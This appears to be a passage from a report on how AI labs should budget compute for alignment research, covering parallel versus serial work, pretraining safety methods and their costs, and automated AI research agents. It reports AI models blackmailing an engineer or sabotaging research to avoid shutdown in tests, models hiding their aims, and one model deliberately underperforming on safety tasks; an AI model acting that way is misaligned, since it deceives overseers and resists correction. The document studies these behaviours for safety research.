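Often the branches are rival approaches to the same problem, and the lab needs only one of them to work. F. M. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, calculated how much more it costs to finish sooner in this case. If each approach has a 20% chance of success, independently of the others, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten will work. The lab can run all ten at once, or run them in batches and stop when one works. If each run takes a week, Scherer's formulas give the following averages.

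| Schedule | Runs used, on average | Weeks taken, on average | Weeks at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten at once | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Two batches of five | 6.6 | 1.3 | 2 |
| Five batches of two | 5.0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| One at a time | 4.5 | 4.5 | 10 |

Running two experiments at a time instead of one saves two weeks and uses half a run more compute. Running all ten at once instead of five at a time saves only a third of a week and uses 3.4 more runs. If a run costs $100,000, the first change costs about $3,600 for each day saved and the second about $147,000. A lab that values a day at $50,000 should run two batches of five.

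Scherer found that this pattern, in which each further saving of time costs more than the last, holds under most changes to the assumptions. Saving time costs even more if later approaches can learn from earlier ones, because a lab that runs them all at once gets its results too late to use them. Running many at once looks better if the lab cares how good the solution is, not just whether it has one, since several successes give it a choice.

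Scherer also warned that a single organisation tends to pursue a narrow set of approaches that its leaders favour. AIs that do research may have the same problem. Trammell notes that copies of one model share their biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

Good coordination reduces the waste. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), teams of AI agents tried to speed up small GPU programs. When the agents shared what they had learned and took on specialised roles, their programs ran in 1.9% to 27.5% less time than those of agents working independently. Sharing without specialised roles did worse than the combination in all seven comparisons, by 1.3% to 33.9%. The task's exact score makes it easy to tell which findings are worth sharing, which would be harder for an alignment team.

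Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a study of US Air Force policy written for the research organisation RAND, concluded that the best time to run rival projects in parallel may be the early, cheaper stages of a programme. For alignment research, that would mean trying many methods on small models and only a few on the largest. The advice fails if results on small models don't carry over to larger ones, because researchers would then eliminate the wrong methods early on.

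### Soares's argument about serial work

Some researchers think all of this matters less than it seems, because the decisive alignment work can't be split into parts and done in parallel. Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early version of this argument in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013; FAI means "friendly AI"). He thought the work of building an unfriendly AI is probably easier to divide among many people than the work of building a friendly one, and needs less "serial depth of research". Anything that speeds up both kinds of work would then favour unfriendly AI.

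Nate Soares illustrated the argument with numbers in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). Suppose aligning a highly capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that many people can work on at once, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, and adding people can't shorten any of them. If the AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If a development brings the AI two years closer, the research won't be finished in time, even if that development also completes all 900 person-years of the divisible work.

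The longest chain is 25 years out of 1,000, so the serial fraction in Amdahl's law is only 2.5%. A field could spend nearly all its effort on work that can be done in parallel and still have its finishing date determined by the steps that must come in order.

Soares's rule of thumb is that research close to observing how current systems behave can run in parallel, while research that needs a new theoretical framework is more serial. Soares has also found that skilled newcomers to alignment usually start their own research programmes and do little to speed up existing ones. If every programme needed 30 years to succeed, starting a hundred new ones wouldn't make the first success come any sooner.

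On this view, giving safety a larger share of compute would mostly support the part of alignment research that isn't delaying the rest. There are at least four replies.

Much of the work can be split up and done in parallel. In the discussion under Soares's post, one reader points out that all its examples come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, whereas engineering can use huge numbers of people at once, as it does in wartime. A defender of Soares replies that alignment isn't engineering yet, because nobody knows what solving it would involve, and that large numbers of engineers will become useful once somebody does. Both could be right about different parts of the field. Searching a model for failures is already close to engineering, unlike deciding what would count as proof that a much more capable system is honest.

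Insight can also come from a wide search. Soares's figure of 30 years is fixed, but the time to a breakthrough surely depends partly on luck. If a programme takes 30 years on average and is equally likely to succeed in any year, ten independent programmes will have their first success after about three years on average. If every programme instead needs at least 10 years before it can succeed, and another 20 on average after that, ten programmes take about 12 years and a hundred take a little over 10. The dispute is therefore largely about the length of that minimum, on which nobody has good evidence. In notes from 2026, the researcher David Demitri Africa reports the view that brute-force exploration can partly replace human intuition in machine learning, while theoretical computer science is slower because it is hard to verify that an abstraction is the right one.

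Another reader of Soares's post suggests that a "craft" of alignment, without a full theory, could be enough for AI of a certain ability, and that researchers could use those systems to improve the craft before anyone builds more capable ones. This would replace one long sequence of steps with many short ones, but each would have to finish before the next generation of AI arrives.

The last reply is that AI researchers could think much faster than people. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, imagine a company whose AI researchers match the best humans, work 50 times as fast, and outnumber a normal company's staff 50 to 1. Their best guess is that it would make algorithmic progress about 20 times as fast. They count 50 times as many workers as only about 3.2 times as much labor (50^0.3), but speed helps even with work that can't be divided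 among them. At 50 times human speed, Soares's 25 years of thought would take six months.

Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to assume the company has no such advantage in training runs, because faster researchers don't make models train faster. In the invented project, staff who worked 50 times as fast would finish 30 days of work in less than one. If they also had ten times the chips, the project would take about 18 days, nearly all of it spent waiting for models to train.

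Soares is convincing about what would follow if alignment research required a long series of steps that must come in order, but much less convincing that it does. The argument is also a weak reason to cut compute for alignment research, because theory needs hardly any chips and taking them from experimenters wouldn't help the theorists. The two kinds of work do compete for people, so the argument is a good reason for a lab with a large compute budget not to move its few theorists onto experiments.

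### Problems that today's models can't show

Sometimes the next step requires a model that nobody has trained yet. A reader of Soares's post gives an example from image recognition. People can't make sense of the patterns that individual filters detect in small networks trained to read handwritten digits, but they mostly can in much deeper networks trained on photographs. A researcher who had only the digit networks could have studied a million of them and concluded that such filters are impossible to interpret.

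Some dangerous behaviour may also appear only in more capable models. If models begin to hide their aims only when they are capable enough to do it well, experiments on weaker models will not show the behaviour arising naturally, however many are run. Researchers can induce it in a weaker model, but then they are studying their own imitation. They can shorten the wait only by training the more capable model sooner, which is capability research.

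Soares objects to the view, held by some people, that serious alignment work should wait for the evidence. He argues that few calendar years may be left once such a model exists, even if many more people are then eager to work on the problem. Steps that take years of thought might then start too late to finish.

A lab can at least finish everything that doesn't need the new model before that model is ready. In the invented project, the first five steps use small models and take 45 of the 70 days. If the lab completes them in advance, it can have an answer 25 days after the large model is ready. With ten times the chips, the wait would be 47 days without this preparation and 20 days with it. Preparation therefore shortens the wait more than the extra chips do, as long as the results from the small models carry over to the large one. If they don't, the lab will have to repeat some of the work,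 but it will already have the tests and the code.

Labs save copies of a new model during training, and researchers can also test these for the behaviour they expect. Finding it in a half-trained copy might give them several extra weeks.

### Finding the critical path

The critical path of a project is the chain of dependent steps that takes the most days. To find it, a planner lists every step, how long it takes and which steps must come before it, then adds up the days along each chain. Only shortening steps on the critical path will finish the project sooner, and the gain stops once another chain becomes the longest.

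Suppose the last step of the invented project also needs a set of answers checked by outside experts, who will finish on day 50. This causes no delay now, because the models aren't ready until day 60. With ten times the chips, the models would be ready on day 37, but the last step would still have to wait until day 50, so the project would take 60 days instead of 47. Doubling the chips for only the trial of 20 versions, which would then take 10 days instead of 20, would save as much time as having ten times the chips.

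Planners often can't list every step of a research project in advance. They can still estimate the serial fraction by giving some teams twice the compute and seeing how much sooner they finish. If the speed-up is *S*, Amdahl's law gives

*s* = 2/*S* − 1

If projects that usually take 12 weeks take 9 with double the chips, the speedup *S* is 1.33 and the serial fraction *s* is about one half. Even with unlimited chips, they would still take 6 weeks. Research times vary too much for one pair of projects to prove much, but the average over a dozen or so would be a useful guide. The estimate holds only for the current staff and tools, since a faster way to interpret results would lower the serial fraction.

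Whether the lab should add compute depends on its deadline. If it needs the answer in 70 days, it can keep the chips it has and use any extra chips elsewhere. If it needs the answer in 60 days, it should double the chips for the 20 versions. If it needs the answer in 45 days, no amount of compute will be enough. The lab will have to start earlier, find quicker experts, drop a step and accept a less certain answer, or postpone whatever the answer is for. On a larger scale, slowing capability research would also give alignment research more time.

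Scherer's rule is to keep spending on speed until the last day saved costs as much as it is worth, provided the deadline can move. A lab should run more approaches at once when the answer is more valuable. An answer that decides whether a dangerous model is released could justify many wasted runs, while a study that will inform next year's methods probably justifies very few. Scherer also found that the number of approaches to try in the first few periods matters much more than the plan for later ones, so a lab can plan one round at a time, using the results of each round to plan the next.

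## Budgeting for runs that train a model from the start

Planning one round at a time works well when a round takes a few thousand GPU-hours. But some safety methods change what a model learns during pretraining, and testing them fully requires training a new model. At the size of a lab's best models, a single test could use a large part of the lab's safety compute for a quarter.

Some alignment methods can only be tested by training a model from the start. These methods filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data, confine it to parts of the network that the lab can remove, add text about how AIs behave, or change when safety data enters training. A finished model has already learned from its data, so researchers can't use it to find out what different data would have produced. They can train it further, but that often hides old knowledge without removing it.

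### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. For some of the models, they first removed documents about biology that might help someone make a weapon. The strictest filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a list of 6,178, which came to about 8% of the pretraining documents. Milder versions ran some or all of these documents through a small classifier to determine which to remove.

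On four-choice questions about this kind of biology, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the strictly filtered one 35%, where guessing would score 25%. More importantly, the filtered models resisted the team's attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further on a small data set), even after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text. A few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards that developers add after pretraining. This resistance matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't recall them.

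Filtering has limits. The filtered models could still answer a question if the prompt included a passage with the answer, and no defence the team tried withstood such a passage combined with fine-tuning. Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on tendencies. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter models from *Safety Pretraining* (2025), the one trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one. It was also easier to push into bad behaviour with a prompt full of bad examples.

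*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test at Anthropic. The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of documents, with and without a filter for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filter cut accuracy on dangerous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed a third of the margin over guessing, and caused no significant loss on harmless questions.

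The team had first compared six kinds of classifier on synthetic documents. The best one needed too much compute to run on all the data, so they tried using it to recheck what a less compute-intensive classifier had flagged. This combination failed in real pretraining, where the models' scores on dangerous questions rose slightly. The team found out only by training models that they had chosen the wrong filter based on the low-compute test.

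Both projects guard against misuse by people, so they are safety research but not alignment research. Chen and colleagues suggest that the same tools could also remove papers describing how an AI might deceive its overseers.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

A filter misses any text its classifier mislabels. Gradient routing is an alternative that tolerates some labeling mistakes. A gradient is the set of changes to a model's parameters that would improve its prediction of an example. Gradient routing blocks some of those changes, so that text on a given subject mostly alters a chosen part of the network. After training, the lab sets the parameters in that part to zero.

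*Gradient Routing* (2024) trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters to confine what it learned from 20 virology-related tokens to a chosen part of the network. The researchers then removed that part and retrained the model on virology text. Its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, was still 0.182 higher than before the removal on dangerous biology, but only 0.032 higher on general text.

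Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* and used it to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The method slowed the learning of everything else by 6%. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of fine-tuning to restore the biology knowledge, about as many as after filtering, compared with 13 million after a standard method for making an already trained model forget. In a smaller test with stories in English and Spanish, the method removed Spanish better than filtering did whenever some of the Spanish text was unlabelled. The unlabelled text mostly changed the part of the network that already specialised in Spanish.

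The latest version gives each dangerous subject its own removable module. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained an 800-million-parameter model with four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. With different modules switched on or off, this model could match five models trained on differently filtered data, using the compute of one run. They also trained models of seven sizes up to 5 billion parameters. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, cautions that nobody has tested the method at frontier scale, and that the tests measured how well the models predict text, not what they can do.

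### Adding text about AIs, and choosing when

Many stories on the internet are about AIs that turn on people, and a model trained on them may learn to behave the same way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary data and one on data with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned option in two-choice scenarios before any further training.

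| Training data | Scenarios that the synthetic documents covered | Scenarios they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then had the same later training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model with the bad examples also did better than the ordinary model, although it had done worse before the later training. A lab that tested its models only at the end of pretraining would have ranked those two models in the wrong order.

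The study has other weaknesses. It trained each model only once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary by chance. Average scores on ability tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. The biggest problem is probably that the safety examples in the later training mostly concerned toxic content and misuse, not deception or seeking power. The 34% therefore doesn't show what a developer could achieve with later training aimed at the right behaviour.

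The timing of the documents mattered less than one might expect. Models that saw them throughout training chose the misaligned option 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models that saw them only in an extra billion tokens at the end, with a tenth as much synthetic text.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the timing of a different set of measures, including rewriting harmful passages to explain the harm and adding examples of refusals. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The models saw only safe text at first, and the measures began after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, or never.

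Models that first saw safety text 20% or 60% of the way through training were the safest with ordinary text generation, but starting at 0% was best with a procedure that discards continuations the model itself would label harmful. Models that started earlier also saw more safety text, so the effect of timing is hard to isolate, although safety did not rise steadily with the amount. A lab would need to know how it will generate text from the model before using these results to choose a starting point.

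### What the runs cost

By the earlier rule of about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹¹) = 2.1 × 10²² FLOP. The table applies the rule to the larger experiments above and to the earlier 100-billion-parameter example, assuming 30% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour. The token count for Roland and colleagues assumes the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

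| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roland and colleagues, largest | 5 billion | 100 billion | 3.0 × 10²¹ | $6,000 |
| Sam and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 600 billion | 6.1 × 10²¹ | $11,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues; Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | $43,000 |
| Example model | 100 billion | 30 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | $34 million |
| A run of 10²⁶ FLOP | | | 10²⁶ | $190 million |

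The rule's factor of 6 is a minimum. O'Brien and colleagues measured 8.32, mainly because they repeated some calculations to save memory. But their chips ran unusually efficiently, so a run took only about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 H100s. Their contract for all the project's pretraining came to $476,000, enough for about 15 such runs at $2 per GPU-hour. A budget should therefore allow for many more runs than the few that end up in a paper.

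The best public guide to how much compute a full-scale run takes is a statement by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect. He wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Many took considerably less, and the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter there points out that the largest models could have exceeded 10²⁶, since the statement covers only "most" of them.

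Training five variants of a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 10²³ FLOP, or 0.1% of a full-scale run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Training five variants at full scale would cost over $900 million, which is probably more than Anthropic's safety research used in the third quarter of 2026. So a lab can try almost any pretraining idea on small models, but at most one or two a year at full scale.

### Extrapolating from a ladder of small runs

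Researchers can avoid full-scale runs by testing a method at several small sizes and extrapolating the trend. This works best for quantities that change smoothly with scale, such as loss. Kaplan notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A series of small runs should therefore give a fairly good estimate of how much a safety method will reduce a model's ability.

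It is a much weaker guide to how well the method will work. Suppose a method cuts a failure rate by 30 percentage points in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, by 27 points at 10²¹ and by 24 at 10²². A straight line through these results predicts a cut of 12 points at 10²⁶. But if each result has a standard error of 2 points, the prediction has a standard error of about 7, so the true cut could be anything from zero to 26 points. Doing four runs at each size would halve the error and still take less than 0.1% of the compute of the 10²⁶ FLOP run.

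Repeating training runs won't help if the trend changes in more capable models. The models that Tice and colleagues trained were too weak to use tools or carry out long tasks, so the study could only measure which option they picked. A model that can plan a deception might behave quite differently.

The choice of measure can also mislead. Roland and colleagues found that removing a module set larger models back further than smaller ones, when each was compared with a model of the same size trained on everything. But the larger models still had more knowledge of the forbidden subject than the smaller ones, and someone worried about weapons should care about that absolute level.

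It is also unclear whether to hold constant the number of synthetic tokens or their share of the training data as models grow. Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic text, 1% of the total. For the example model, 1% would be 300 billion tokens, while 5.5 billion would be only 0.02%. If every run on the ladder uses 1%, the results won't show whether 5.5 billion tokens would have been enough.

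### Continuing to train an existing model

A lab can also train a finished model on the new data. Training the example model on 50 billion tokens of that data would cost about $56,000, compared with $34 million to train a new model, and the test would use a model of realistic size.

This suits methods that add training data. In Tice and colleagues' study, adding documents late in training had most of the effect of a full run with less than 1% of the compute. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also added documents after pretraining, about the principles a model should follow. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had seen.

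Continued training is a poor test of filtering because the model already has the knowledge that filtering would have kept out. A lab that tried to make the model forget it would be testing a weaker method, and might wrongly conclude that filtering doesn't work. In Shilov and colleagues' study, an attacker undid that weaker method with 13 million tokens. For methods that add text, continued training can instead overstate the effect. When Tice and colleagues measured models before later training, the added documents had the largest effect if the models had seen them last, and some of that effect may be due to recency.

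### Adding the method to a run that will happen anyway

The lab will train its next model anyway, so it could include the method in that run. The extra compute is often small. Building and running the filter in O'Brien and colleagues' project took at most 0.83% as much compute as training the model, and the percentage should be lower for larger models because the classifier can stay the same size. Removable parts may take more compute. A 6% slowdown on a 10²⁶ FLOP run would cost about $11 million.

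If a lab tests an alignment method only in the training run for its next product, it has no matching model trained without the method for comparison. The new model differs from the previous one in its data, size and later training, so if it behaves better, the lab can't tell why. The method may also make the product worse, and a loss of 2 to 4 points on capability tests could be enough for managers to refuse the trial.

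When a method is applied late in training, the lab can avoid paying for a second full run by branching. It saves a copy of the model 90% of the way through the run, then finishes training twice, with and without the new data. For a 10²⁶ FLOP run, repeating the last 10% would cost about $19 million, compared with $190 million for a second full run. Tice and colleagues did this for some of their smaller models. Branching can't test a method that has to be applied from the first token.

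### What later training can achieve

Before training a model from the start, a lab should check whether training after pretraining could achieve the same goal. The best evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which addresses a known fault in Claude models. In fictional test scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer or sabotaged research, for example to avoid being shut down.

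The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on 30 million tokens of examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations. The misbehaviour rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens. The team got the same improvement from 3 million tokens of examples in which Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. That model also did better on a broader audit than the models trained on examples that resembled the test.

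For the example model, training on 3 million tokens would take less than two GPU-hours, compared with 17 million GPU-hours for pretraining. Writing and revising the examples would take more compute, but still very little.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, together with stories about admirable AIs. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In experiments on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

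These results partly support the case for changing pretraining. The team thinks the fault arose because the safety training had gaps, and the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs. In one test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. But the results also show that a lab can later change what the model expects of AIs with millions of tokens, without repeating a pretraining run of trillions.

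There is less evidence that this will keep working. Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic data on how the methods scale, and can't rule out situations in which Claude would still do harm. Anthropic has used the methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but it also changed other parts of their training.

Nobody seems to have compared good later training with pretraining on text about AIs. A lab could do this with two small models of 6.9 billion parameters, one pretrained with the text and one without. It would then give one copy of each model ordinary later training and another copy the kind Kutasov and colleagues used. The two pretraining runs would cost less than $100,000. If the text made no difference to the copies trained with Kutasov and colleagues' method, there would be little reason to test it at full scale.

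### When a full-scale run is worth the money

A full-scale run is justified only if cheaper approaches can't answer the question and the answer would change what the lab does with several models. The question of when to start a safety measure doesn't qualify yet, because a cheaper experiment could help answer it. Repeating Sam and colleagues' four schedules five times would cost about $230,000 and would show whether the differences between them are real.

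The case for large runs that train a model from the start is stronger for filtering. A very capable model might work out the filtered knowledge from the ordinary science left in its training data, or from a few papers it finds online. Experiments on small models can't test this because small models don't reason well enough, and continued training can't because the existing model already has the knowledge. If a company used the results to decide whether it could safely release a model's weights, a mistake would be permanent. The case is similar for removable modules, since their main benefit is to replace several frontier-sized runs with one.

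A full-scale test of filtering needs at least two models, one filtered and one unfiltered. One of them can be the model the lab was already going to release, so the test adds only one run. That run would cost $190 million, between a third and two thirds of what Anthropic's safety research may use in a quarter, and it would delay any work that depends on the result. The lab might recover some of the money if it could offer the unfiltered model to vetted biologists. A lab that can't afford the full-scale test could train both models, each with a tenth of the compute, for about $38 million in total. It would then have to extrapolate the results tenfold instead of several thousandfold.

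The two models should train on the same number of tokens, with harmless documents in place of those the filter removed. Both should then get the lab's best later training, including refusals and any method for making a model forget, so the lab can measure what filtering adds to these cheaper safeguards. Testers should attack both models by fine-tuning them and by putting relevant papers in the prompt, and should include some questions that nobody consulted when designing the filter. With only one model of each kind, the lab can't measure chance variation at full scale, so it should estimate that variation beforehand from repeated small runs.

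The lab should also decide in advance how large a difference would change its plans. If it would release the same model with the same safeguards whatever the result, it should use the compute for something else.

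## When AI systems do the research

In the budgets so far, people design the experiments and chips run them. An AI agent that designs experiments uses chips itself. A lab can then add research labour by using more inference compute, but it has to split one pool of chips between running the agents and running their experiments.

AI systems already do some of the research at AI companies. According to *When AI builds itself*, writing the code, running the experiment and producing the result now take almost no human time at Anthropic, but they still require compute. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that agents at OpenAI produce more than three days of research output for every day of human work. That figure is OpenAI's own measurement and covers all kinds of research.

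By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher who used coding agents was spending more than $600 a day on tokens, and the top tenth were spending more than $7,000, according to Gear Live (2026). At $2 per GPU-hour, $600 would pay for 12 or 13 GPUs running around the clock, and $7,000 would pay for nearly 150. The actual GPU counts are lower if OpenAI values tokens at the prices customers pay, because those prices include a profit.

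### What each type of work could use

Cotton-Barratt's three types of alignment work would use the pool differently. Empirical research needs both inference and experiment compute. Cotton-Barratt considers it the most obvious fit for current agents, because it needs mostly the same abilities as capability research, which companies are already working to automate. Agents would relieve the staff shortage but not the other limits on each line of research, such as models recognising when they are being tested. The earlier ceiling of about 7.4 million GPU-hours for one thorough programme would still roughly apply, but a lab could reach it much sooner.

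Conceptual research needs inference compute but hardly any experiments. At $4 per agent-hour, a published figure discussed below, 1,000 agents working around the clock for a year would cost $35 million, about as much as pretraining the 100-billion-parameter example model. The agents could easily use that much compute. Cotton-Barratt expects conceptual research to be harder to automate because it has no verifiable signal of progress. He also counts designing benchmarks as conceptual work, although today the people who run the experiments usually do it.

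*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) outlines a programme in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. The programme's final product is an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (secretly working against its developers). Agents can run many experiments to inform that estimate, but somebody still has to work out how to combine the results into a probability.

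Direct work on a particular system, such as auditing its training data, needs more compute as the system grows. An AI the size of the example model could read all 30 trillion tokens of the model's pretraining data in about 5.6 million GPU-hours, a third of what pretraining takes, if it read as efficiently as it trained. An auditor a tenth of the size would need 560,000 GPU-hours. Supervising reinforcement learning could take even more. An overseer as large as the model would roughly double the compute that the lab uses to generate text if it wrote as much about each practice attempt as the attempt contained. Direct work is therefore the type most likely to use a fixed share of a lab's compute productively as its models grow.

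### Nine agents and a weak teacher

The best-known experiment in automated alignment research concerns weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. This stands in for people supervising AIs more capable than themselves. A method's score is the share of the performance gap it recovers. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on the correct answers.

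*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, so each training run took less than two hours. The agents proposed ideas, trained models, submitted predictions for scoring and shared their findings in a forum. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000 in tokens and training, or $22 per agent-hour.

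The agents were not much cheaper than the people. Fourteen eight-hour days of human work would cost $16,800 at the $150 an hour that a later study paid its researchers. The agents got much further for a similar cost, though they could submit unlimited answers for scoring.

Their methods transferred unevenly. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, neither of which the agents had worked on. The second best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. The team tested only one idea in a simple way, so this is weak evidence that such methods can't scale. But it shows that a method that scores 0.97 on a small model may do very little for a large one.

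### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers a wider range of problems. Agents tried to fix ten faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, in models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five benchmarks at once, and a separate program rejected methods that clearly damaged its abilities.

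Anthropic reports in its summary that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. They also helped on a benchmark that the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and the check on abilities used too small a sample to reject a drop of that size.

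For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. For each of the seven faults that the researchers worked on, the agents found a better method, after 6.4 hours on average. Five agents at $4 an hour each use at most $128 of inference in that time, while eight hours of a researcher's time costs $1,200. The comparison is biased towards the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of about 150 noisy scores.

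The agents did equally well whether or not they started from a researcher's idea. But in April, giving each agent a different but vague direction had helped a lot. Without one, the agents soon settled on similar ideas. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people still play a pivotal role in automated research, particularly in coming up with ideas, but it studied the creation of benchmarks. These findings are consistent if agents can find methods by themselves once they have a good measure, but still need people's help to create it.

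Scoring research on a poor measure can waste the whole budget. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on only one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads), the team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It widened the gap by 12% on a second benchmark and closed 2% of it on a third.

The team also ran two much larger searches, on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each used 12 agents with eight H100s apiece for a week, or about 16,000 GPU-hours. In the audit used for scoring, one AI tries to draw bad behaviour out of another and a judge rates the result from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The average rating fell from 6.2 to 4.9 for the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 for the larger. On the larger model, the agents found their best method with 80 hours left, and the remaining 7,700 GPU-hours, nearly half the total, produced no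 further improvement.

The last experiment was closer to direct work. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. It tried more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on the audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 was working towards that audit, so the figures probably overstate how close it came to Anthropic's full training.

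### How well agents choose experiments

An agent that chooses better experiments needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability on eight research tasks, such as selecting training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked under the same conditions, and *TasteVal* compared models with the best human attempt on each task.

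Claude Opus 5.5 used experiment compute 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It needed about 17 hours on the chip to match what the best expert achieved in 40. Efficiency among the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months. A lab that gives the models the full 40 hours therefore shouldn't expect its results to improve as fast as efficiency has.

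Most of the tasks concern AI research in general, and all have a clear score. For four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule to make the tasks more like real research. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who had seen the rule, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. The models also misjudged noise more often than the best experts did. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed, whereas in the best human attempts, the experts measured the noise first and ignored improvements smaller than it. An alignment team that relied on such an agent might need to set aside extra compute for repeats.

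Nobody has a comparable test for alignment research as a whole. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) proposes one, which would show which models are good at which safety tasks. Some narrower benchmarks exist, such as AuditBench for finding hidden faults in models. A broad one could also reveal a model that does worse on safety research than its other abilities suggest. frmsaul notes that OpenAI has already caught one model, GPT-6 Astra, deliberately underperforming on safety research tasks. An agent-hour costs the same for alignment and capability research but may not yield the same value, and the benchmark would help someone setting a budget compare how much of each it buys.

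### What $1 million buys

Chen and colleagues put the inference cost of an agent at roughly $4 an hour. If experiment compute costs $2 per GPU-hour, then

agent-hours = budget ÷ ($4 + $2 × *g*)

where *g* is the number of GPU-hours of experiments that each agent-hour calls for. The table applies this to a budget of $1 million. The third row uses the eight H100s per agent from the two larger searches, and the last is a guess at what work on a much larger model might need.

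| Work | GPU-hours per agent-hour | Agent-hours | Experiment GPU-hours | Share spent on inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 0 | 250,000 | 0 | 100% |
| Training small models | 1 | 167,000 | 167,000 | 67% |
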